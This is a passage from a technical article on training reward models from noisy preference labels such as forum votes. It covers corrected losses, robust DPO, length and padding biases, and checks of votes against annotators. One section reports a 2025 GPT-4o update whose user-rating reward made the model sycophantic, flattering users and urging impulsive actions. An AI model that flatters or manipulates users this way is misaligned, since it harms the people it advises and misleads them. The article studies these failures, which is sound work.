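Suppose the developer estimates from agreement rates, hand labels or an anchor that votes are 70% accurate. Knowing this doesn't correct the 30% of labels that are wrong, but she can change how firmly the reward model fits each label, which pairs it trains on, and the penalty it minimizes.

### Soft targets and discarded pairs

The label model already gives a probability for each pair, and the reward model can train on that probability directly. If $q$ is the probability that A is better and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the penalty becomes

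$$q\,\log(1+e^{-d}) + (1-q)\,\log(1+e^{d})$$

which is lowest at $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For the Git question, the probability of 63% gives a target gap of 0.55 points in favor of A. With a firm label, $q$ is 1 and a larger gap always lowers the penalty, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

In the running example, the target gap is 1.79 when votes, acceptance and length agree, but only 0.09 when votes differ from the other two. The smaller target reflects the label model's uncertainty about which answer is better, but it trains the reward model to score the two answers as nearly equal, even if one is far better and the signals failed to show it.

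Discarding uncertain pairs avoids this. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which votes and acceptance agree, she keeps 56% of the data, and the share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 19%. The discarded 44% contain only about 7% of the total information, because for answers of similar quality, the information in a label is proportional to the square of its signed accuracy. But the discarded pairs are not a random sample, since they include those from the Git question and from every other question on which the asker and the readers wanted different things.

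### The corrected loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, keep every pair and change the penalty so that the errors cancel on average. Their general version allows a different flip rate for each true label. Preference pairs in random order need only one rate, $\varepsilon$, and the corrected penalty is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{penalty for the recorded label} \;-\; \varepsilon\times\text{penalty for the reverse label}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

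With a flip rate of 0.3, the recorded label's penalty gets a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and the reverse label's gets −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. To see why this works, let $L$ be the penalty under the true label and $R$ the penalty under the wrong one. The record is right 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is

$$0.7\,(1.75L - 0.75R) + 0.3\,(1.75R - 0.75L) = L$$

The terms in $R$ cancel, which leaves the penalty that a correct label would have given. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

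The corrected penalty is also noisier than the ordinary one. In the earlier case, where the model already scores the better Git answer two points above the other, the ordinary penalty is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a wrong one. At a flip rate of 0.3, the corrected penalties are −1.37 and 3.63. Weighted by how often each label occurs, they average 0.13, the ordinary penalty for a correct label, but they are 5 points apart instead of 2. In general, the correction multiplies the spread by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, and the variance by the square of that, which is 6.25 here.

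The same factor appears in a guarantee for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO computes a response's score from how much more probable the response has become since training began, and then uses the same Bradley-Terry penalty. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the corrected loss to it and proved that the error is at most proportional to

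$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of parameters}}{\text{number of pairs}}}$$

The proof covers a simplified class of models. If each signal's errors were random, the formulas would give these weights and data requirements:

| Signal | Flip rate | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reverse label | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6 times |
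| Acceptance | 35% | 2.17 | −1.17 | 11 times |
| Length | 42% | 3.63 | −2.63 | 39 times |

For the Bradley-Terry penalty, the correction subtracts a constant times the score gap in favor of the recorded answer. At a flip rate of 0.3, the constant is 0.75. The corrected penalty stays convex, as Natarajan and colleagues prove for losses of this type, so it doesn't create false minima for simple models. But it has no lower limit, so a network large enough to memorize individual pairs can keep reducing the total indefinitely by widening the gap on each pair, including the mislabeled ones. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee therefore weakens as the model becomes more flexible.

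A gentler alternative puts the flip rate into the predicted probability. If the model gives A a probability $p$ of being better, it should expect the *record* to favor A with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that number. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this form and prove that, with the right flip rates and unlimited data, it leads to the same model as clean labels. The table compares how strongly each penalty pushes the scores toward the recorded answer, at a flip rate of 30%:

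| Penalty | Model favors the recorded answer by two points | Model favors the other answer by two points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Soft target of 70% | −0.18 | 0.58 |
| Corrected loss | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| Flip rate in the predicted probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |

When the predicted probability includes the flip rate, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also makes the model's own early mistakes hard to correct.

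These corrections need a value for the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. A weak supervision estimate could be used instead, but its errors would affect the correction. If a share $s$ of the labels favors an answer, the corrected loss treats the underlying preference as $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Suppose the true preference is 90% and votes are 70% accurate, so that 66% of the labels favor the better answer. With the inflated vote accuracy of 77% from the exposure example, the correction recovers a preference of only 80%. With an accuracy of 65%, it gives 103%. No score gap can produce a preference above 100%, so training widens the gap without limit. Slightly overestimating the accuracy of votes is therefore safer than underestimating it.

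### What uniform correction changes

A uniform flip rate of 0.3 turns a true preference of 90% into 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. This flip rate pulls every preference toward 50% but never across it. Natarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, with equal flip rates, the best guess from noisy labels matches the best guess from clean ones.

| True preference | Share of labels that agree | Score gap, clean labels | Score gap, noisy labels | Score gap, soft target of 70% |
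|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 2.94 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 66% | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 60% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 54% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The corrected loss recovers the gaps shown in the clean column. Ordinary training on the noisy labels keeps the gaps in the same order but shrinks them to about 25% to 40% of their clean size. Soft targets with the same value for every pair shrink the gaps further, because the labels already contain the flips and the targets allow for them again. Soft targets are therefore useful when they differ between pairs, as the label model's do.

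With ample data, then, uniform correction mainly changes the scale of the scores. Scale has no effect on a system that generates several responses and shows the one with the highest score. It matters when a developer trains an assistant to maximize the score while penalizing it for drifting from its starting point, because the penalty has more influence when scores are smaller. But the developer could get much the same result as correction by reducing the penalty. Correction also adds no information. Flips shrink the differences that training has to detect, so ordinary training, like corrected training, needs about six times as much data to put two similar answers in the right order.

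Real datasets are finite, and in experiments random flips make the trained model worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with ordinary DPO on labels with 10% random flips won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on the original labels. With 30% flips, it won 34.5%. Down-weighting suspicious pairs raised the win rate above 50% at every flip rate, although the method caught only 30% to 31% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the other pairs. It also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, so part of its advantage must come from something other than correcting for them.

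Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, used summaries of Reddit posts to compare several penalties. ("Metadata" in the title means a small set of clean labels, not votes or timestamps.) With 30% of the labels flipped at random, DPO with the corrected loss beat ordinary DPO on 54% of prompts and lost on 12%. DPO with uniform soft targets won on 11% and lost on more than a third. We would expect this pattern from the table of score gaps if scale mattered, since the corrected loss enlarges the gaps and soft targets shrink them. Ordinary DPO with a weaker penalty on drift might therefore have achieved some of the gain.

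### When errors depend on the pair

Take pairs in which one answer is concise and the other is padded, and suppose the concise one is better in 60% of them. Readers who skim tend to reward padding. Votes are therefore right in 95% of the pairs where the padded answer is better, but in only 70% of those where the concise answer is better. Overall they are 80% accurate, well above the running example. Yet the share of labels that favor the concise answer is

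$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.44$$

A reward model trained on these labels will reward padding, and more data will only increase its confidence. Applying the corrected loss with a uniform flip rate of 20% makes the problem worse because it moves every preference further from 50%, so a preference of 44% becomes 40%.

Xu and colleagues' experiments show a similar failure. They flipped labels according to features of each pair, such as the lengths of the responses and how predictable the text was, and then trained a small language model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by a language model. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs:

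| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss, one flip rate | Flip rate estimated for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The uniform correction helped a little at lower flip rates, but at 40% it did worse than no correction and worse than chance. Xu and colleagues' method estimates a flip rate for each pair while it trains the language model, and it lost almost no accuracy as flips increased. The gain in the quality of generated text was smaller. At 40% flips, responses from the model trained with this method beat the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for ordinary DPO.

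These results probably overstate how well the method would handle votes. The simulated errors came from the same kind of formula that the method fits, though the method used only the length features. Those features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, neither of which depends on which response is longer. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that voters favor the longer answer, which is the error in the padding example.

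### Visible and invisible errors

A reward model can learn to favor padding because it is visible in the text, but exposure mostly isn't. In the exposure example, votes were right in 90% of the pairs where the better answer had more exposure and 50% of the rest. If the text contains no trace of exposure, a reward model can't distinguish the two groups, so the training labels effectively have a uniform flip rate of 30%, which preserves the order of the responses.

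The errors that most distort the estimate of accuracy therefore differ from those that do the most damage in training. Exposure inflated the estimated accuracy of votes from 70% to 77%, but its effect on the reward model tends to average out. In contrast, the triplet method estimates the accuracy of length correctly in the basic running example, but a reward model trained on labels inferred from length would learn only to prefer longer text.

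The averaging fails if exposure correlates with style. Suppose two answers are equally good, one terse and one detailed, and the answer with more exposure wins the vote 70% of the time. If each style has more exposure equally often, the labels favor neither. But terse answers are quicker to write, so suppose they arrive first and get more exposure in 65% of such pairs. The labels then favor terseness in

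$$0.65 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.56$$

of pairs, and the reward model learns a preference for it that more data won't remove. The bias is modest because it is the product of two imperfect links, from style to exposure and from exposure to votes.

Forum answers also contain more direct clues. A late answer may mention "the answer above" or a recent software version, and a popular one may include a later edit that thanks readers for their votes. A developer can measure such clues without hand labels by training a classifier to predict from the text which of two answers came first. If it does no better than chance, the text probably reveals little about posting time. If it reaches 65%, as it could in the example above, she has reason to worry, although some of what it detects may be real differences in quality. During training, she can also add a term for the difference in posting time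 to the reward model's predicted probability, so that this term can account for the effect of exposure instead of the scores. She then drops the term after training.

Even an invisible error averages out only across many similar pairs. The Git question appears once in the dataset, and a large network may memorize its label.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that reward models often rely on length, phrasing and style, and that fixes for one specific bias tend not to work outside narrow settings. Their model computes each score as a sum of non-negative factors and pushes most of them toward zero, on the theory that the remaining factors will reflect meaning. This may remove accidental patterns, but if voters really prefer padding, it is less likely to remove that preference, because padding then helps predict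 the labels across the whole dataset.

### Methods from 2026 for pair-dependent noise

Some newer methods try to find the bad labels during training. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which looks for labels that contradict those of similar texts. Like CleanRM, it uses optimal transport, but it needs no clean labels because it matches the recorded labels with the reward model's current predictions. It matches only part of the data at each step. If the developer estimates that 20% of the labels are wrong, it leaves out the 20% with the largest mismatches.

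The main test used ratings of single responses, converted to good or bad, with 20% of the training labels flipped. The scores are again $R^2$ on clean test labels:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Flip rates in the predicted probability | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| SelectiveRM, ignoring text similarity | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
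| SelectiveRM | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain comes from leaving out labels that disagree with the model's predictions, and comparing similar texts adds a little more. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train an assistant, its safety score on HarmBench rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

SelectiveRM is meant for noise that varies from one response to another, but these tests flipped labels at fixed rates regardless of the text, so the results show only that it removes random errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern, as in the padding example. If most padded answers have high votes, the wrong labels will match those of similar texts, and the method would discard the minority of labels that are correct.

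Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained model rates as unlikely, on SHP, the Reddit dataset with vote-based labels. It flagged 47.8% of the examples, compared with 1.4% to 6.1% in the three test datasets. Many of the flagged votes are probably just hard to predict from the text, since SHP's labels would be little better than coin tosses if every flag were right. Pan and colleagues didn't test SelectiveRM on SHP, where a developer who set its threshold from this figure would discard nearly half of the examples.

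Qu and colleagues instead learn a weight for each pair. A small network sets the weight from the assistant's current scores for the two responses. To train that network without clean labels, they translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the assistant's preference between the responses stays the same after the rewording. The flips were again random. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of ordinary DPO:

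| Labels flipped | Summaries, corrected loss | Summaries, learned weights | Dialogue, corrected loss | Dialogue, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| 30% | 53.6% | 61.1% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| 40% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 41.4% | 40.6% |

The learned weights still have a clear lead on summaries with 40% flips, but not on dialogue, perhaps because the network could barely distinguish correct pairs from flipped ones there. On dialogue with 40% flips, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.52 and flipped pairs 0.50, compared with 0.72 and 0.33 on summaries with 20% flips. A simpler rule, which weights each pair by the assistant's current confidence in its label, did just as well as the learned weights on summaries with 30% flips.

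The rewording test would not expose a visible bias either. An assistant that has learned to favor padded answers will favor them however the prompt is worded, so it will pass the test.

### User approval as a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal's errors were visible in the text, as the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

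OpenAI considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable response, and this agreement is visible in the response's text. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

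A uniform flip rate would not have fixed this, for the same reason that it doesn't fix a preference for padding. Testing with users didn't fix it either. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and compared versions partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results looked good, but the test shared the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the user data when it decided to release the model. It has since said that it is adding a sycophancy test.

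## Comparing vote-trained models with human annotation

Testing votes against a measure that doesn't share their bias requires people to read both responses and choose between them. But annotators make mistakes too, so a signal that matches their choices 63% of the time is probably more than 63% accurate.

### Allowing for the annotators' errors

The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently, their agreement moment is the square of their signed accuracy. The moment here is 2 × 0.726 − 1 = 0.452, and its square root is 0.67, so each annotator is about 84% accurate. She can then serve as an anchor. If votes match her choice on 63% of pairs, their signed accuracy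 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.63 - 1}{0.67} = 0.39$$

or an accuracy of 69%.

The size of the correction depends on how often annotators agree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers comparing summaries agreed 72% of the time. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful.

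| Annotators | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each | Accuracy of a signal that matches them 63% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 84% | 69% |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of labelers | 77.3% | 87% | 68% |
| Summaries | 72% | 83% | 70% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 82% | 71% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 92% | 65% |

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an even lower agreement rate, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. A signal that matched those workers 63% of the time would do as well as the researchers did.

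The correction is unreliable when some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose annotators are 97.5% accurate on half the pairs, and the other half are so close that they choose at random. They still agree 72.6% of the time, but their average accuracy is 74% instead of the 84% it would be if all pairs were equally hard. If a signal matches them on 63% of pairs and is also random on the close ones, it is right on 77% of the clear pairs and 64% overall.

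The summaries allow a rough test of which description is more accurate. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have risen to 78% if all pairs were equally hard and researchers were as accurate as labelers, but only to 73% if half the pairs were clear and half were coin tosses. The simple correction therefore looks reasonable for summaries.

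Shared tastes are a bigger problem. Suppose each annotator is 75% accurate, but they all like long answers, which raises their agreement to 72.6%. A signal with no bias toward long answers that matches the annotators' choices 63% of the time is 76% accurate, so the correction to 69% is too small. If the signal is also biased toward long answers, part of the 63% comes from that shared bias, and the correction can make a poor signal look good.

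The correction should also be smaller when the comparison uses a majority of several annotators. If three annotators are each 84% accurate and err independently, their majority is 93% accurate. A signal that matches this majority 63% of the time is only 65% accurate.

### Votes and independent raters on the same items

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare answers from Reddit. Averaged across fields, the experts preferred an answer with many upvotes to one with fewer 62.4% of the time. They agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs, and correcting for their disagreement raises the estimated accuracy of votes to roughly 66%.

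With only 65 such pairs, the margin of error on the 62.4% is about 12 percentage points. The rates ranged from 40% in technology to 80% in history, but the technology figure comes from one expert and ten pairs, so it is weak evidence that votes fail on technical questions.

Xu and colleagues also compared the experts' written reasons with those of crowd workers from an earlier study. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 explanations and crowd workers in 20 of 50. Crowd workers were more likely to base their decisions on conciseness or specific details. The two groups judged different questions, but the contrast suggests that checking votes against crowd workers' judgments could miss votes for answers that are clear but wrong.

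A larger test used the image game mentioned earlier, described in *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018). About 50 players judged each of the 400 pairs. The majority preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of pairs, and in nearly 90% of those where one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its subreddit. Individual errors have little effect on the majority of about 50 people, so these figures need almost no correction.

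A reanalysis in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) found that a single player preferred the higher-scoring image only about 57% of the time. It calculated that Reddit's votes reveal less about which image people prefer than a poll of three people would, even though most images had hundreds or thousands of votes. The results of both analyses may differ from those of a test on random pairs, because every pair included at least one image from the top quarter of its subreddit.

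Votes on Stack Exchange also agree well with human annotators when the contrast between answers is extreme. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to compare the most upvoted answer with the worst answer to the same question. The annotators preferred the most upvoted answer in 79% of 134 pairs.

Results from Brainly, another question-and-answer site, are less favorable. *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (2018) found a correlation of 0.23 between the ratings that site users and crowd workers gave the same 116 answers. Under the normal approximation used for Stoddard's results, the users' ratings would match the crowd workers' preference in 57% of pairs. Crowd workers' and experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 on a sample of 50 answers, which corresponds to agreement on 71% of pairs.

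The invented figure of 70% for votes is therefore plausible for ordinary pairs, if slightly high. None of these studies tested random pairs from Stack Exchange, the main source of vote-based training data.

### When a model differs from its labels

A reward model can be more accurate than the votes it learns from because random errors average out, but it can also be less accurate because developers use it to score text unlike the forum answers it trained on.

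Rosset and colleagues trained a small model, with about 220 million parameters, on Stack Exchange votes alone and tested it on answers that language models had written to 500 difficult research questions. It agreed with the majority of at least three annotators on only 38.3% of pairs of answers, which is worse than random guessing.

The model's errors were systematic. Of seven sources of answers, it ranked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, highest on average and GPT-4 second from the bottom. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to differences in style between human and machine writing, noise in the votes, and the lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. They added training pairs designed to teach specific principles, such as preferring an answer that uses relevant evidence. Agreement rose to 66.8%, slightly above the 65.4% GPT-4 achieved as a judge.

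The upvote-only model also did badly on the web-browsing answers mentioned earlier. It matched annotators on 51.1% of pairs, compared with 56.7% for the length rule.

Larger models transfer better. Wang and colleagues, in the WorldPM study, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. One of their tests was Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on three other preference datasets: HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labeled, the model-rated UltraFeedback, and a larger collection called RLHFlow. The table compares the results without any adjustment for style:

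| Training data | Pairs | Chatbot Arena | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 800,000 | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Quora votes | 800,000 | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit votes | 800,000 | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 62.1% | 62.8% | 81.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 60.9% | 63.1% | 82.8% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 65.5% | 67.4% | 86.0% |

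(The last two columns are averages over several tests. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety.)

The 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange were about as useful as 7,000 carefully annotated ones. At Lambert's prices, 7,000 pairs would cost $7,000 to $70,000, or more with several annotators, as in HelpSteer2. With the same number of pairs, RLHFlow gave results 2 to 5 points better than Stack Exchange. These gaps don't measure the error rate of votes, because the annotated datasets and the tests both contain responses from language models, whereas people wrote the forum answers.

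If Arena visitors agree with one another as often as InstructGPT's training labelers did, the corrected accuracy is 69% for the Stack Exchange model and 58% for the Reddit model. Wang and colleagues paired Reddit comments by votes alone, without Stanford's condition on posting time, so differences in exposure may explain part of the Reddit model's poor result.

A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 62.9% on Chatbot Arena, within 0.1 points of the model trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer across topics. But votes on proofs can't teach a model much about travel advice, so the training may mainly teach it to apply standards of quality it had already learned from its pretraining text.

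### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured how the Bradley-Terry penalty on separate test pairs changed as training went on:

| Test pairs | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response has a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error | Improves | Improves | Improves |
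| Correctness can be checked, as in math or code | No improvement | Mixed | Improves |
| People or a language model gave a subjective preference | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Noise in the subjective tests can't fully explain the last row, because the 7-billion-parameter model trained on RLHFlow scored 65.5% on Chatbot Arena, so models trained on votes still had room to improve. Wang and colleagues suspect conflicting tastes, particularly over length and formatting.

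To test this, they predicted each annotator's choice from the difference in the reward model's scores and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The style terms can account for the annotators' taste in formatting separately from the reward model's scores. The adjustment had little effect on HelpSteer2 but a much larger one on Chatbot Arena and on labels from GPT-4, and its effect grew with more training and larger models. Arena visitors therefore seem to share a taste for certain styles, which makes their agreement an unreliable basis for the correction described above.

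After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labeled tests, but more training data still didn't help, so style explains only part of the problem.

The training records show that the model's own bias toward length weakened during training. Very early on, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the answer with more votes was longer, but only 57% of those where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The correlation between the model's choices and length fell but remained above the correlation between votes and length.

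A model trained on too few votes can therefore favor length more than voters do, and more data reduces that excess. The padding example in the previous section is different because the voters themselves favored padding.

The choice of judge can hide this progress. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and the chosen responses became shorter as training continued. On Arena Hard, where the instructions to the language-model judge mention conciseness, results improved until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which has no such instruction, results for the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 600,000 pairs.

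### Whether a larger lead makes a better label

Independent raters agreed with votes more often when the scores were far apart, so we might expect pairs with large leads to train better reward models. Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group:

| Lead in votes | Chatbot Arena | Checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
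| 1–2 | 63.1% | 59.4% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| 3–5 | 62.6% | 59.5% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 59.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 60.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

They conclude that the lead doesn't matter. The first two columns support this, but the other two show differences of 4 to 6 points in opposite directions. (RM-Bench covers chat, code, math and safety, and its chat questions test whether a model notices inserted factual errors.)

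Stanford's advice to prefer pairs with a vote ratio of at least two comes from an experiment on a cooking subreddit. A model trained only on such pairs, with at most five per post, predicted votes better on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 and about as well on the rest. The limit per post also reduces overfitting, so the ratio may explain only part of the improvement.

Part of the conflict may come from measuring vote gaps by lead in one case and by ratio in the other. Two votes against one is a lead of one but a ratio of two, while 110 against 99 is a lead of eleven but a ratio of 1.1. Most Stack Exchange replies have fewer than ten upvotes, so many pairs in Wang and colleagues' smallest-lead group would pass Stanford's ratio threshold.

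The tests also measure different things. Stanford's models predict votes on the same subreddits they trained on, with an overall accuracy of 72% to 73%. That figure measures how predictable the votes are, and is weak evidence of how often the models pick the better answer. Cleaner votes should improve it. Wang and colleagues train on forum answers but test on chatbot replies, and this mismatch may limit accuracy more than noise in the votes does. We could separate the two effects by testing the four models in the table on new Stack Exchange votes, and Stanford's two models on Chatbot Arena, but neither group reports doing so.

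The amount of data matters as well. If a threshold raises the accuracy of votes from 70% to 80%, each remaining pair carries 2.25 times as much information, so the threshold helps if at least 44% of pairs remain. That gain could be noticeable with about 46,000 training pairs, as in the cooking subreddit, but it should matter much less with millions.

Votes may also be less reliable on some sites than on others. Wang and colleagues tried discarding pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange. They didn't run this test on Reddit. A vote threshold could likewise matter more on a site with less reliable votes.

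When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the Stack Exchange pairs they had discarded, it matched Arena visitors only about 38% of the time. Reversing its choices would give 62%, about the same as the model trained on the pairs they kept. They take this as a sign that the discarded votes reflect real preferences, and they advise against filtering. But the discarded pairs were ones where voters disagreed with a reward model that tends to match Arena visitors. A model trained on those pairs would choose differently from the visitors whether the votes were mistakes or real preferences.

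Pairs with accurate labels aren't always the most useful for training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's annotated pairs and ranked the pairs by how strongly the models favored the annotators' choice. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the 500 highest-ranked test pairs. But a model trained on only the highest-ranked tenth of the training data did worse than models trained on some of the lower-ranked tenths, apparently because it learned surface patterns that were enough to separate such easy pairs. Selecting pairs with large vote leads could have the same drawback. *VPO* (2024) avoids a threshold by converting the two vote counts into a target probability for each pair, so pairs with close votes stay in the dataset with less certain labels.

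### Votes as a first stage before human labels

Votes may be most useful in two-stage training, where a model trains first on inferred labels and then on a smaller set of human labels. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2021. For models with more than about a billion parameters, the first stage clearly improved accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 labeled pairs, but the benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs.

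The transfer worked better when they replaced each comparison with two separate labels, "good" for one answer and "bad" for the other. The change added about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suggested that a model trained on the original comparisons learns a detailed ranking, which it may later have to unlearn. Their final tasks were comparing summaries, completing descriptions of events and answering ethical questions, so the results are weak evidence about preferences between chatbot replies.

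WorldPM tested the idea on more relevant data. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy after fine-tuning, first without and then with initial training on 15 million vote pairs. All scores are adjusted for style.

| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Math problems | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
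| Well-written but wrong or off-topic answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

The first stage helps most with math and with small annotated datasets. It adds 1 to 2 points on Chatbot Arena, even though adding more data didn't improve subjective results when training on votes alone. It makes little difference on harmlessness, which is unsurprising because votes on technical answers rarely concern harm.

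The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. The models with a first stage also trained on 15 million more pairs of answers, and some of the gain, particularly in math, could come from the text of those answers. Training another model on the same answers with shuffled labels, or with no labels, would show how much.

The gains carried over to training an assistant. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on their own preference data, after first training one of them on votes, and used each to train an assistant. On their internal tests, the assistant whose reward model had also learned from votes scored 64.5 on code and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for the other assistant. The gain on open-ended questions was only about one point.

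Kim and colleagues trained an assistant directly on votes to write replies for a mental health forum. Human raters gave its replies an average of 4.27 across five qualities, including empathy and safety, compared with 2.95 for the forum's own comments and 4.33 for GPT-5-nano. A further stage of training on 675 human-rated pairs brought it within about 1% of GPT-5-nano. But the raters never saw replies from the starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, so much of the assistant's lead over the forum's comments could have existed before the training on votes.

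## Experiments that combine weak preference signals

The vote-trained models in the previous section gave acceptance at most a small bonus. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) ran the full weak supervision procedure on preference pairs. They wrote several labeling functions, combined them with Snorkel's label model and trained a reward model on the result. Their labeling functions use only the text of the responses, so the experiment doesn't test the procedure on metadata such as votes or acceptance.

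### Labels from features of the text

They used four datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers for Anthropic compared about 169,000 pairs of chatbot replies. In MT-Bench, annotators who were mostly graduate students compared about 3,300 pairs of replies from six models. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. One ranks replies by GPT-4's overall score. For the other, the company Argilla averaged GPT-4's ratings of separate qualities, such as truthfulness and honesty.

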